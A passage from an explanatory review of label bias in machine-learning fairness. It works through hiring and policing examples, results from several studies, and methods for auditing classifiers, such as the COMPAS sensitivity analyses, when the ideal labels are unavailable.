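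A model trained on these employees uses their group and their files but not the interview results. It predicts a 70% chance for new applicants from group A and 80% for those from group B. Both figures are too high because the people hired had better interviews than most applicants, but the error is larger for group B. A firm that required a 75% chance would accept all of group B's applicants with these files and none of group A's.

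The proof follows the same steps. Rambachan and Roth split each person's expected outcome into the average for people with the same recorded features and a deviation that reflects the unrecorded information. People are selected if their deviation is above a cut-off. A higher bar raises that cut-off, which can only raise the average deviation of those selected. The argument also works in reverse, so if the manager had favoured group B and hired anyone with a chance of at least 30%, the model would predict only 60% for that group.

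Rambachan and Roth's main example is police searches, where being selected is a burden. Officers who are biased against black pedestrians search them on weaker grounds and so find contraband on a smaller share of them. A model trained on the results then predicts a lower risk for black pedestrians than it would have if the officers had been fair.

The reversal depends on what the firm asks the model to predict. The table shows two common alternatives, using the same manager and applicants.

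| What the model predicts | People in the training data | Prediction for group A | Prediction for group B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good performance | Only those hired | 70% | 80% |
| The manager's decision to hire | All applicants | 60% | 40% |
| Being hired and performing well | All applicants | 42% | 32% |

In the last two rows, the model inherits the manager's bias. Rambachan and Roth note that developers of hiring tools often train on past decisions, and that some medical applications use the combined outcome, which treats everyone who was not selected as a negative case. This is label bias, and in the last row it means that 36% of group B's good performers have a negative label, compared with 16% of group A's.

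Rambachan and Roth tested these predictions on records from New York City's stop-and-frisk programme, which covered over 350,000 searches from 2008 to 2013. They took searches of black and white pedestrians, split them at random into two parts, and used one part to estimate the chance of finding contraband. In the other part, they kept only searches above a chosen level of estimated risk, as if the rest had never happened, and set a lower threshold for black pedestrians to simulate bias. They then trained new models without the officers' stated reasons for each stop, which served as the unrecorded information.

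As the simulated bias grew, the model that predicted contraband placed fewer black pedestrians in the riskier half, while the models that predicted the search itself or the combined outcome placed more of them there. The simulation confirms the theory on realistic features, but Rambachan and Roth built the theory's required conditions into it, so it doesn't show how often real decision-makers meet those conditions.

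The reversal also occurs when the decision-maker's judgements contain some random error. Removing group membership from the features makes the result less predictable, because its direction then depends on which features the borderline cases have. If the remaining features identify the group perfectly, the full reversal still occurs. A strong group proxy can therefore help the disadvantaged group here, whereas it hurts that group when the labels are flipped.

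Rambachan and Roth warn that discrimination based on stereotypes, or on less accurate judgements of one group, may have different effects. They also assume that the outcome is measured without bias, which is doubtful if the manager who hires people also rates their work. If the manager gives a bad rating to 30% of group B's good performers, the model's prediction for group B falls from 80% to 56%, below group A's 70%. A flip rate of 12.5% would be enough to cancel the reversal, because it would lower group B's prediction to 70%.

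## How much discrimination flipped labels cause in experiments

Two arguments support calling label bias a primary source of discrimination rather than one data fault among many. Zhang and colleagues argue that labels define the right answer, so classifiers inherit any bias in them. This is true almost by definition, but measuring how much harm follows takes experiments. The second argument is empirical: when researchers add different faults to the same data, flipping labels does more damage than removing people.

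### Flipped labels and missing people

Ceccon and colleagues compared the two faults on seven datasets. Five are tables of records: Adult (incomes above $50,000 in the US census), COMPAS, Crime (violence in American communities), Folktables (employment) and German (credit risk). The other two are the NIH's chest X-rays and Fitzpatrick17k's photographs of skin conditions. They used Adult twice, grouping people first by gender and then by marital status, for a total of eight comparisons.

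In the training and validation data, Ceccon and colleagues either flipped a share of group B's positive labels to negative or deleted a random share of group B's examples. They left the test data unchanged. They then trained ordinary classifiers without group membership as a feature, repeating each setting ten times. The table gives the average gap in true positive rates, group A's minus group B's, using logistic regression for the five tabular datasets. The last column gives the strength of the group proxies, measured by how well a model can predict group membership from the other features, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

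| Dataset | No added bias | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped | Group B deleted | Proxy strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult (gender) | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.93 |
| Adult (marital status) | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.99 |
| COMPAS | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Crime | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| Folktables | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.68 |
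| German | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.79 |
| NIH chest X-rays | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Fitzpatrick17k | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.89 |

On the chest X-rays, flipping a fifth of women's positive labels did more harm than training on no women. Removing group B from the training data widened the gap significantly only on the X-rays and Adult (gender), and it narrowed the gap on Adult (marital status). Ceccon and colleagues conclude that label bias is "critical" and that researchers have overemphasised under-representation in training data.

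Adult (gender) is a partial exception. Deleting every woman from the training data widened the gap as much as flipping a fifth of women's positive labels, and with a random forest it widened the gap more (0.30 against 0.20). But deleting 80% of the women left the logistic regression's gap at 0.09, so the damage came only when the classifier had almost no women to learn from.

How relevant these figures are to real discrimination depends on how realistic the flip rates are. The callback experiments in hiring implied flip rates of roughly 8% to 26%, and 20% is the only rate in the table within that range. At that rate, the gap grew by between 0 and 13 percentage points. The much larger gaps in the next column occurred when nobody in group B had a positive label.

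The comparison is also uneven because deleting people at random doesn't distort the odds of a positive label, as losing only the files of qualified applicants would. The experiment therefore provides good evidence that a low head count is less harmful than flipped labels, but little evidence about selection that depends on the label.

### When the gap stays small

Flipping labels barely changed the gap between groups on COMPAS and Folktables, but on COMPAS it made the classifiers much worse for both groups. The positive label there is "did not reoffend". With correct labels, the logistic regression recognised 85% of white and 68% of black defendants who didn't reoffend. After Ceccon and colleagues flipped all of the black defendants' positive labels, it recognised 22% and 7%. Both rates fell by over 60 points, so the gap stayed almost the same. A support vector classifier, another standard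 method, recognised nobody in either group, which gives a gap of zero.

One would expect harm to spread like this when a classifier can't tell the groups apart, and COMPAS and Folktables have the weakest proxies of the eight comparisons. Group B is also only 11% of Folktables. If the Folktables features carried no information about race, flipping every positive label in group B would raise everyone's threshold for a positive prediction from 50% to only about 55%.

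The four comparisons with proxy strength above 0.9 had the four largest gaps once all positives were flipped. Ceccon and colleagues tested the connection between proxy strength and the gap by removing the features most correlated with group, one at a time. As the proxies weakened, the gap grew more slowly with the flip rate, most visibly on Adult. Some of the removed features presumably also help to predict income, so weaker proxies may not fully explain the slower growth.

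Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) had found a similar pattern in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*. They relabelled 25% of one group's sick patients as healthy in eleven combinations of dataset and group attribute. The groups ranged from hard to tell apart (men's and women's retinas, 0.64 on the same scale) to almost perfectly distinguishable (men's and women's chest X-rays, 0.99). Accuracy didn't fall significantly in any combination below 0.9. Above that, it fell mostly for the mislabelled group. The retinal dataset was the smallest, so the lack of a significant effect there is weak evidence.

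A group's size and the way the developer sets the cut-off also matter. The mammography study *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* used scanner manufacturers as groups, because a model can identify the manufacturer perfectly from the image. The task was to sort breasts into low and high density. In one group at a time, the researchers took 30% of the patients in the less dense of the two high-density categories and relabelled them as "low", reasoning that real mistakes happen near the boundary. They then set a single cut-off that gave a 10% false positive rate on a validation set with either clean or biased labels. For comparison, they divided the images into random thirds, which no model can tell apart.

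| Mislabelled group | Share of images | True positive rate, clean training labels | After mislabelling, cut-off set on clean labels | After mislabelling, cut-off set on biased labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fujifilm | 2.7% | 92.3% | 75.0% | 72.8% |
| GE | 8.3% | 91.4% | 78.0% | 72.6% |
| Hologic | 89.0% | 91.5% | 89.8% | 51.8% |
| A random third | 33.3% | 91.6% | 91.0% | 82.6% |

The small groups suffered whether the validation labels were clean or biased, because the model learned a separate, lower score for their dense images while the cut-off suited Hologic. For Hologic itself, clean validation labels almost undid the harm, because the cut-off moved down with the scores. With biased labels, many dense images with high scores were labeled "low" and looked like false positives, so the cut-off had to rise to keep the false positive rate at 10%. The harm to Hologic's patients from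 the same flips was therefore either 2 points or 40, depending only on which labels were used to set the cut-off after training.

### Selection bias that depends on the label

Legast and colleagues set label bias against a wider range of selection biases. They took records of 649 Portuguese school students and of about 7,000 students on each of two Open University courses, and treated the original results as the ideal labels. Boys or men were group B. The label bias was the score penalty described earlier. The selection bias came in three forms:

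- Random selection removes members of group B at random.
- Self-selection removes mostly group B's lower scorers. It could arise if women applied for jobs in male-dominated fields only when they were highly qualified.
- Malicious selection removes group B's positives and group A's negatives, as someone might do to exaggerate the difference between the groups.

Label bias made random forests much less accurate and less fair on the original results. On the social science course, where men were under 12% of students, overall accuracy barely changed, but the differences between the groups' error rates grew. Random selection had almost no effect on the two large datasets and little on the small one. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) similarly reports that random undersampling of synthetic data had no effect on fairness except in degenerate cases.

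Self-selection and malicious selection also had little effect on fairness with the full Open University data, except when malicious selection was extreme. But when Legast and colleagues withheld the most useful features, such as how often students logged in, and kept only 9 of the 17, both made the models clearly less fair. Self-selection also reduced fairness on the small school dataset.

The odds rule for selection helps explain why weak features matter. Suppose malicious selection removes half of group B's positives and half of group A's negatives. This halves the odds of a positive label in group B and doubles them in group A, so a model that can identify the groups predicts a positive label only when the true chance is above 67% in group B or 33% in group A. Few people fall between those thresholds if good features put nearly everyone's chance close to 0% or 100%, but many do if the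 features are poor. By contrast, a large score penalty also fails students whose features predict a comfortable pass.

Label bias and selection bias have no common scale, so it is hard to support the claim that label bias is "much worse". At an intensity of 0.5, random selection removes half of group B, while label bias takes about 5 points off every boy's grade, if grades span the full 20-point range. The pass mark is 10, so this would fail most boys who deserved between 10 and 15. Few schools mark that unfairly. The claim that label bias is worse is more convincing on the large datasets with good features, where selection bias had little effect at almost every intensity.

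Legast and colleagues also chose datasets in which both groups pass at nearly the same rate, with differences of 3 to 6 percentage points. Similar base rates make it easier to say what a fair model should predict. But the results may not hold where base rates differ widely, as in Ceccon and colleagues' Crime data, where 73% of mainly white communities have a positive label, against 18% of the others.

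### Whether to leave group B out

If labels for group B are biased, a developer might sometimes do better to train without the group. Ceccon and colleagues found that even at a flip rate of 20%, deleting group B gave a smaller gap in six of eight comparisons.

Most of those differences are small compared with the variation between runs. On Crime, leaving group B out narrowed the gap by 0.11, with a standard deviation of 0.17. The improvement clearly exceeded one standard deviation only on Adult (marital status), at 0.13 against 0.06, and there leaving the group out had narrowed the gap by 0.07 even without flips. An average over ten runs varies less than a single run, so the pattern may be real, but it is too weak to act on.

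Legast and colleagues' results give the idea some conditional support. Under malicious selection, training without group B brought the gaps close to zero on every dataset. Accuracy held up on the full Open University data but fell where data were scarce or the features were weak.

Leaving group B out of training works only if a rule learned from group A also suits group B. Equal base rates alone don't guarantee that. On the Adult dataset, a logistic regression trained without women recognised 41% of the women with high incomes, down from 53%. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion. Their more modest advice is to prioritise testing over training when using scarce, carefully labelled data on group B, which seems sensible whether or not omission helps.

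### More labels can widen the gap

Collecting more data is a standard response to an unfair model. Li and colleagues tested its effect when the new labels are as biased as the old ones. They studied active learning, in which an algorithm chooses which cases people label next, usually those with the least certain predictions. Three of their five strategies were also designed to reduce the difference between groups.

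Their first experiment used the Adult dataset. They treated its recorded incomes as biased labels for a quantity more worth predicting, such as pay in line with skill. To simulate ideal labels, they changed randomly chosen women's negative labels to positive until women and men had the same share of positive labels. They started with 10 labelled people and acquired up to 200 more labels. A strategy called fair active learning worked when judged by the recorded labels, since the accuracy gap, which favoured women, shrank. But measured against the simulated ideal labels, predictions were less accurate for women than for men, and the gap grew with each batch.

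Part of that gap comes from the simulation. Based on the base rates Ceccon and colleagues report, the simulation had to change the labels of about 22% of women with negative labels to positive, regardless of their education or job. No classifier could identify these women, even one trained on the ideal labels. The growth of the gap is better evidence than its size, because it suggests that a model trained on more labels learns their bias more thoroughly.

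Li and colleagues' second experiment used real disagreement over 1,471 tweets, each judged offensive or not by about ten crowd workers. The ideal label was an earlier majority vote by workers told to consider context, and the observed label was the verdict of whichever worker was most biased against African American English. Again the difference in accuracy between dialects shrank on the observed labels and widened on the ideal ones. Li and colleagues call this a worst case, since a real project would rarely get the most biased annotator every time. They add that the ideal labels may also be biased, in which case the experiment understates the problem.

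In both experiments, the observed labels also made the wrong group look disadvantaged. A strategy that collects extra labels for whichever group has the lower measured accuracy would therefore have collected them for men in one experiment and for tweets in standard English in the other.

Li and colleagues treat the incomes recorded in Adult as biased, but Ceccon and colleagues test against them as if they were correct. If Li and colleagues' simulated labels were the ideal ones, 64% of women's positive labels would have been wrong before Ceccon and colleagues flipped any. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that their "unbiased" test sets are random samples of the original data, and Jones and colleagues say that some of their medical datasets probably already contain missed diagnoses. Such experiments measure what extra flips do to a dataset, and the "no added bias" column is not a baseline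 free of discrimination.

### Biased outlines in images

In a 2026 study of image segmentation, Parikh and colleagues used a collection of 30,000 pictures of faces. They shrank the outlines in some of the women's pictures and left the men's unchanged. They scored each prediction by the area it shared with the true outline, as a percentage of the total area the two covered. Men's scores were 5.5 points higher than women's when half of the women's outlines were shrunk, 17.0 points higher when three-quarters were, and 21.0 points higher when all were.

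The jump after the halfway mark fits the theory for yes-or-no labels. Every shrunken outline labels a pixel at the edge of a woman's face as background, so once most outlines are shrunken, the model does best by predicting background there. The direction of the error also mattered, since the true gap was only 1.65 points when half of the women's outlines were too large instead of too small.

The biased labels also made the model separate men's and women's pictures more in its internal representation. The distance between the average man's and the average woman's picture rose from 7.5 with correct outlines to 19.0 when all the women's outlines were wrong. Jones and colleagues similarly found that diagnostic models trained on biased labels encoded more information about group when the images contained more of it, while models trained on clean labels showed no such tendency. Label bias rewards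 a model for using whatever proxies for group the data contain.

These experiments all add errors by design or, with the tweets, select the worst annotators. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (Parikh, Das and Feragen, 2025) studies bias that arose more naturally. Its breast MRI dataset has two outlines of each tumour, one by expert radiologists and one by existing software, which is less accurate for younger patients. Developers increasingly train on such machine-made labels to save money. The table shows how well two models matched the radiologists' outlines, on an overlap score from 0 to 1. Both models were trained on equal numbers of patients from each age group.

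| Training labels | Aged 40 or under | Aged 55 or over | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radiologists' outlines | 0.730 | 0.770 | 0.040 |
| Software's outlines | 0.680 | 0.746 | 0.066 |

The software's labels widened the gap by 66%, which shows that label bias can do harm even when nobody injects it. But most of the gap existed without those labels. A gap of 0.036 remained when each age group had the same mix of easy and hard cases. The younger patients' tumours were larger and more varied, and the researchers conclude that they are harder to learn. Label bias could still cause some of the remaining gap if radiologists are also less accurate on younger women's denser breasts.

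### Where missing people matter more

Under-representation can matter a great deal in some tasks. *Investigating Demographic Bias in Brain MRI Segmentation* (2025) describes a study of models that outline the prostate in MRI scans, trained on different proportions of black and white patients. Unbalanced training sets produced significant racial bias, and a balanced one gave the best results across both groups. This is probably because the same organ can look different in different patients, so training on one group helps less with the other. In income or loan data, the rule for one group may fit the other well enough that a few hundred extra rows change little.

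Experiments have also rarely compared flipped labels with biased features. Neither Ceccon and colleagues nor Legast and colleagues distorted the features for one group while leaving the labels correct, and Ceccon and colleagues list feature bias among the subjects for future work. We therefore can't conclude from their experiments that label bias causes more discrimination than feature bias, which kept everyone in group B from being hired in one version of the hiring example.

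## Testing and auditing a model when the ideal labels are missing

Developers usually test a classifier on records kept out of its training data. If a firm's recruiters mislabelled the training records, they mislabelled the test records in the same way, so a classifier that has learned their bias gets a good score.

Suppose a classifier predicts every ideal label in the hiring example correctly. It accepts 400 applicants from each group, but 120 of those it accepts from group B have negative observed labels. Measured against the observed labels, its accuracy in group B is 88% and its false positive rate is 16.7% (120 of 720 negative labels), while in group A it appears to make no mistakes. A classifier that copies every observed label, including the wrong ones, appears to make no mistakes in either group.

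| | Perfect classifier, observed labels | Copying classifier, observed labels | Copying classifier, ideal labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy in group B | 88% | 100% | 88% |
| True positive rate, A and B | 100% and 100% | 100% and 100% | 100% and 70% |
| False positive rate, A and B | 0% and 16.7% | 0% and 0% | 0% and 0% |
| Share accepted, A and B | 40% and 40% | 40% and 28% | 40% and 28% |

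When we test against the observed labels, the perfect classifier violates equalised odds, the copying classifier satisfies it, and both satisfy equal opportunity. Demographic parity is the only one of the three criteria that the perfect classifier satisfies and the copying classifier doesn't, and only because the groups have equal ideal base rates.

A classifier's measured accuracy can rise as the labels get worse. The next table uses the earlier three bands of files and a classifier that knows each applicant's group and learns the observed probabilities exactly.

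| Flip rate in group B | Files accepted from group B | Accuracy in B, observed labels | Accuracy in B, ideal labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | Strong and good | 82% | 82% |
| 20% | Strong and good | 77.6% | 82% |
| 30% | Strong | 77.2% | 76% |
| 50% | None | 80% | 60% |
| 80% | None | 92% | 60% |

At a flip rate of 80%, so few people in group B have a positive label that rejecting the whole group matches 92% of the labels. Favier and colleagues point out the same pattern in Wick and colleagues' simulations. As label bias grew, the ordinary classifier's score on the biased labels first fell and then recovered, because its predictions came to depend on group membership alone.

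### Whether fairness costs accuracy

Wick and colleagues argued that the labels used to measure accuracy often contain the bias that a fairness constraint is meant to remove. They were objecting to the long-held view that fairness and accuracy trade off. The reasoning behind that view was that a constraint rules out some classifiers, and the best remaining classifier can't fit the labels better than the best one in the full set.

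To test this, they needed data with both ideal and biased labels. They generated some, making the features and ideal labels independent of group before adding label bias. They also took the COMPAS records, treated the recorded outcomes as ideal, and added biased labels. In one version, they dropped some of these records so that the groups had equal base rates. They measured fairness by dividing one group's acceptance rate by the other's, so a ratio of one means demographic parity. They measured accuracy with an F1 score averaged over both classes. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives that the classifier finds.

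One study compared an ordinary classifier with three pushed towards demographic parity, all trained on biased labels. On the COMPAS records with equal base rates and a label-bias setting of 25%, fairer classifiers were less accurate on the biased labels but more accurate on the ideal ones. The fair classifiers' advantage on the ideal labels grew as the researchers added more label bias.

The ideal labels themselves satisfied demographic parity, so this result might seem inevitable. Wick and colleagues reply that a fair classifier can still be useless, for example if it accepts people at random. That is a good answer, but the result depends heavily on equal base rates. When they left the base rates in the COMPAS records unequal, fairness at first reduced accuracy even on the ideal labels, and improved it only once they had added enough label bias.

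A variant of the hiring example shows why. Suppose only 36% of group B's applicants are qualified, and flipped labels lower the recorded rate to 34%. Raising group B's acceptance rate from 34% to group A's 40% would turn a shortfall of 2 percentage points, relative to the share who are qualified, into an excess of 4. If flips had lowered the recorded rate to 28%, raising the acceptance rate from 28% to 40% would turn a shortfall of 8 points into the same excess of 4.

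### Which measures label bias distorts

Legast and colleagues checked five common measures on their student data. They trained models with three learning algorithms, with and without corrections for bias, and scored every model on both a biased version of the test set and the original.

| Measure | What it uses | Distorted by label bias? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Predictions and labels | Yes |
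| Equalised odds | Predictions, labels and group | Yes |
| Generalised entropy index | Predictions and labels | Yes |
| Demographic parity | Predictions and group | No |
| Consistency | Predictions and features | No |

The generalised entropy index measures how unequally a classifier's decisions benefit people. It assigns a benefit of 0 to someone wrongly rejected, 1 to someone correctly classified and 2 to someone wrongly accepted. On the observed labels, the copying classifier gives everybody a benefit of 1, so the inequality is zero. On the ideal labels, 120 people in group B get a benefit of 0. In Legast and colleagues' tests, the index always showed less unfairness on the biased labels than on the original ones. Another measure, consistency, compares each person's prediction with those of the five people most like them.

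For label bias, the table follows from the definitions, since a flipped label can't affect a measure that doesn't use labels. Selection bias distorted all five measures, because removing people changes the group being averaged, but the distortion was usually smaller than with label bias. Demographic parity made the models look fairer than they were when the weaker members of group B had selected themselves out, and less fair than they were when the selection was malicious.

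Legast and colleagues adopt two terms from Wachter and colleagues (2020). A fairness measure is "bias preserving" if a classifier that predicts its target labels without error always satisfies it, and "bias transforming" if such a classifier can violate it. Equalised odds is bias preserving, so the copying classifier satisfies it. The same classifier violates demographic parity, which is bias transforming. Legast and colleagues add that equalised odds is no longer bias preserving when it is measured against ideal labels.

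Label bias doesn't distort demographic parity, but demographic parity doesn't measure errors such as accepting unqualified people. An auditor who has only the observed labels therefore has to choose between demographic parity and error measures that label bias distorts.

The error in an equalised odds audit depends on whose labels were flipped. The invented classifier from earlier accepts 80% of group B's qualified applicants and 15% of its unqualified ones, compared with 95% and 5% in group A. If the 120 flips are random, the 280 remaining positives are a representative sample of group B's qualified applicants, and the group's measured true positive rate stays at 80%. Its measured false positive rate rises to about 26%, because the classifier accepts 96 of the 120 mislabelled people and they are counted as false positives.

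Now suppose that the recruiters failed the 120 weakest qualified applicants in group B, and that the 80 whom the classifier rejects are the weakest of those. The classifier then accepts all 280 qualified applicants whom the recruiters passed, so its measured true positive rate in group B is 100%, above group A's 95%. An auditor who checked equal opportunity would conclude that the classifier favours group B, even though it rejects a fifth of that group's qualified applicants.

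### What the observed labels leave open

An auditor who sees a recorded base rate of 28% in group B can't tell how it arose. If 40% of the group's applicants are qualified, the recruiters flipped 30% of the positive labels. If 35% are qualified, they flipped 20%, and if 28% are qualified, they flipped none. Collecting more files won't help, because all three explanations predict the same files.

How we should judge a classifier depends on which explanation is right. A classifier that accepts 400 people from group B could be perfect if 400 are qualified, but if only 280 are, at least 120 of its acceptances are mistakes. Favier and colleagues prove that whenever their model of label bias can explain a dataset, more than one set of flip rates can explain it. The data alone therefore can't show which cut-off each group should have.

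The data can still rule out some explanations. If recruiters flip positive labels to negative at a uniform rate ν, no type of applicant can have an observed positive rate above 1 − ν, so the highest observed rate in the group limits how large ν can be. If 90% of group B's applicants with some type of file have positive labels, the recruiters can have flipped at most 10% of the group's positive labels. Correcting for a 10% flip rate would raise group B's base rate only from 28% to 31%. If group A's labels are correct, uniform flips could explain at most about 3 points of the 12-point gap between the groups.

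The ceiling can be higher than the real flip rate. In the three-band example, 63% of group B's strong files have positive labels, so the ceiling is 37%, while the real rate is 30%. By the same reasoning, the lowest observed positive rate limits how many negatives can have flipped to positive. So if some people in each group are almost certain to have a positive label and others are almost certain to have a negative one, uniform flips can't explain a difference in base rates. Favier and colleagues consider that condition too strict to use as it stands.

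The ceiling is also unreliable in small samples, where a high positive rate may be luck. If the true rate is 70%, at least nine people in a sample of ten will have positive labels about 15% of the time. A more serious weakness is that the ceiling applies only to uniform flips. Under a score penalty, a positive rate of 90% among the strongest applicants doesn't limit how many borderline applicants had their labels flipped.

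Fogliato and colleagues used the ceiling to estimate the flip rate in COMPAS, where the "positive" label is re-arrest. This assumes that some defendants in each group are certain to reoffend. With four standard learning methods, the estimated flip rate was 12% to 18% for white defendants and 7% to 12% for black defendants, with standard deviations of 5 to 11 points across random splits of the data. Under the stronger assumption that the features fully determine who reoffends, the estimates rose to about 55% and 43%.

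Fogliato and colleagues attribute these results to unrealistic assumptions and poor predictions. If nobody's re-arrest can be predicted with certainty, the highest observed rate stays below 100% even if no labels were flipped, and the method counts the shortfall as label bias. A group whose behaviour is harder to predict will therefore seem to have more wrong labels.

### How much label bias would overturn a finding

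An auditor can calculate how much label bias would change a conclusion without estimating how much there is. Fogliato and colleagues developed this kind of sensitivity analysis for risk scores. They vary α, the share of all white defendants who reoffend without being re-arrested. The flip rate is the share of reoffenders who are not re-arrested. About 39% of the white defendants in the COMPAS data were re-arrested, so an α of 12% would mean that 51% reoffended and that the flip rate was 24% (12/51).

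In 2016, ProPublica reported that among defendants who weren't re-arrested, black defendants were more likely than white defendants to have a high-risk COMPAS score, and that among those who were re-arrested, white defendants were more likely to have a low-risk score. For white defendants, these rates were 23% and 48%. A popular response was that such gaps only reflect black defendants' higher re-arrest rate. Fogliato and colleagues asked whether the gaps would disappear if both groups actually reoffended equally often, which requires an α of 12%.

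The answer depends on how COMPAS had scored the hidden reoffenders. Counting them as reoffenders lowers the 48% figure only if fewer than 48% of them had low-risk scores, which means more than 52% had high-risk scores. Removing them from the non-reoffenders raises the 23% figure only if fewer than 23% of them had high-risk scores. These conditions can't both hold, so hidden reoffending can't shrink both gaps, however common it is. If between 23% and 52% of the hidden reoffenders had high-risk scores, both gaps are wider than they appear.

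When α is 12%, Fogliato and colleagues' formulas give ranges for the true error rates among white defendants. Between 37% and 60% of reoffenders could have had low-risk scores, and between 4% and 29% of non-reoffenders could have had high-risk scores. Most of these possible rates imply larger racial disparities than those measured with re-arrest data.

ProPublica's critics defended COMPAS as calibrated, meaning that black and white defendants with the same score were re-arrested at similar rates. Fogliato and colleagues tested how fragile this finding was, both for COMPAS and for a score they built from Pennsylvania sentencing records. The Pennsylvania score appeared to overestimate white offenders' risk.

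| Finding based on re-arrests | Test | Hidden white reoffenders needed to overturn it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| COMPAS is calibrated | Regression on score and race | 4% of white defendants in the worst case, about 7% however they are distributed |
| COMPAS is calibrated | Comparison at each of ten score levels | 20 people, all at level 8 |
| Pennsylvania score overestimates white offenders' risk | Regression on score and race | 3% of white offenders |
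| Pennsylvania score overestimates white offenders' risk | Comparison at each of ten score levels | 1,001 of 31,607 white offenders |

Twenty people is an extreme case, because level 8 already had the largest racial difference. But when Fogliato and colleagues allowed no more than 10% of the reoffenders at any level to be hidden, 30 people were still enough. In Pennsylvania, the 1,001 people would be 6.9% of all white reoffenders, so a small difference in the chance of arrest could explain all of the apparent bias against white offenders.

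These thresholds assume that hidden reoffenders have the scores that change the result most. In Fogliato and colleagues' simulations, hidden reoffenders were spread across the range of scores, so the true thresholds are probably higher. Whether real label bias exceeds them depends on the crime. Surveys suggest that white Americans are at least as likely as black Americans to use or sell drugs, yet black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. That implies a relative flip rate above 50% for drug offences, far above the thresholds. Arrests for violent crime seem to be less biased, so a fairness finding based on violent re-arrests is much more reliable than one based on all re-arrests.

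### Looking for traces of label bias

Ceccon and colleagues propose a measure of label bias that needs no ideal labels. They train a classifier on the observed labels and check how well its scores separate positives from negatives. Their "separation difference" is the average of two quantities:

- The chance that a positive from group A outranks a negative from group A, minus the same chance within group B.
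- The chance that a positive from group A outranks a negative from group B, minus the chance that a positive from group B outranks a negative from group A.

With ideal labels in the three-band example, both quantities are zero. With a 30% flip rate and a classifier that can identify the groups, the comparison within groups gives 0.833 − 0.778 = 0.056, and the comparison across groups gives 0.943 − 0.659 = 0.284. The separation difference is therefore 0.17.

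The measure responded well when Ceccon and colleagues injected known faults. It rose as they flipped more of group B's positive labels, and stayed fairly steady when they deleted group B's records or added group proxies. On COMPAS, however, it barely moved as they flipped labels, perhaps partly because the proxies there are weak. If the features in the three-band example carried no information about group, the comparison across groups would give −0.056, and the two quantities would cancel exactly. But the measure did rise on Folktables, whose proxies are no stronger.

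A real difference between groups can produce the same value. If group B's applicants with strong files really were qualified only 63% of the time, with similar shortfalls in the other bands, the files would be identical and the separation difference would still be 0.17. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to tell corrupted data from sound data in which the groups differ. They also give no threshold for how much bias is too much. In the Adult dataset, 45% of married people and 7% of the others have high incomes. They report considerable label bias between these two groups, although the recorded incomes could all be accurate.

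Favier and colleagues test for label bias by assuming uniform flips and one of two kinds of equality between groups, then checking whether the observed data fit. If ideal labels are independent of group given the features, the groups' positive rates must follow a straight-line relation. If the groups instead have equal ideal base rates, each group's observed rates allow a range of possible ideal base rates, and the two ranges must overlap.

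One of their datasets fails the straight-line test but passes the equal-base-rate test. It has 30 men and 30 women at each of three degree levels. The men's positive rates are 33%, 67% and 67% for bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees, and the women's are 33%, 33% and 67%. No straight line relates the women's rates to the men's, because men with master's and doctoral degrees have the same rate while women with those degrees don't. But the men's figures are consistent with an ideal base rate from 33% to 83%, and the women's with one from 17% to 67%. Label bias could therefore explain the data if the shared base rate is between 33% and 67%.

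Data can pass a test even if no labels were flipped. For example, if women with any given degree were really two-thirds as likely to be qualified as men with that degree, their rates would also lie on a straight line. Flipped labels can also fail a test if the equality assumption is wrong or the flips cluster among borderline cases. The tests also require exact observed probabilities, which no real dataset provides. They are most useful for rejecting a particular account of how the bias arose.

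### Certifying individual predictions

An auditor may not need to know which labels are wrong if the errors couldn't have changed a decision. Li, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Certifying the Fairness of KNN in the Presence of Dataset Bias*, apply this idea to k-nearest neighbours, which predicts the most common label among the k past cases most similar to a new one. They call a prediction fair against label flipping if correcting any set of up to n wrong labels in the training data would leave it unchanged.

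Suppose K is 9, and seven of an applicant's nine nearest neighbours have positive labels. Correcting two of those labels could cut the majority to five against four, and correcting a third would reverse it, so the prediction is safe against two wrong labels. But developers choose K by testing several values on the same data, so wrong labels can also change K. With 2,000 files and up to ten errors, there are about 3 × 10²⁶ possible corrected datasets, too many to check one by one. The method calculates bounds that cover all of them at once, and returns either "certified" or "unknown". It can also require the same prediction for anyone who differs from the applicant only in a protected attribute such as sex, or slightly in the numerical features.

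The guarantee is strong but covers only a limited number of errors. The hiring files contain 120 wrong labels, and in the worst case all of them could be among one applicant's neighbours, so even a unanimous vote would be safe only if K were at least 241. An "unknown" result isn't evidence of discrimination. If fewer predictions are certifiable in group B, the reason could be label bias, or that qualified and unqualified people in that group have more similar files.

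### Auditing with a trusted second label

The most direct solution is to have trusted assessors judge some cases again. Researchers can use dual-label data for this, but a firm has to create its own, and what it learns depends on which files it chooses. If it reviewed only the cases where the classifier disagrees with the label, it would find that the perfect classifier was right, since all 120 of its apparent false positives would turn out to be qualified. But it would learn nothing about the copying classifier, which never disagrees with the labels.

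A random sample works for both. Of 200 files from group B, about 80 would belong to qualified applicants, and the copying classifier would reject about 24 of them. The estimated true positive rate would be 70%, with a margin of error of about 10 points. That is precise enough to distinguish the copying classifier from the perfect one, but not to detect a difference of a few points between groups.

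Bakalar and colleagues at Facebook describe a similar audit of the people who label posts as bullying. Experts in the company's policy judge a subset of the posts again, and the team treats their verdicts as the truth. They don't simply compare the labellers' error rates between groups, because these depend heavily on how many easy cases each group produces. A group that posts more birthday greetings, which are easy to judge, will have a lower false positive rate whatever the labellers' attitudes.

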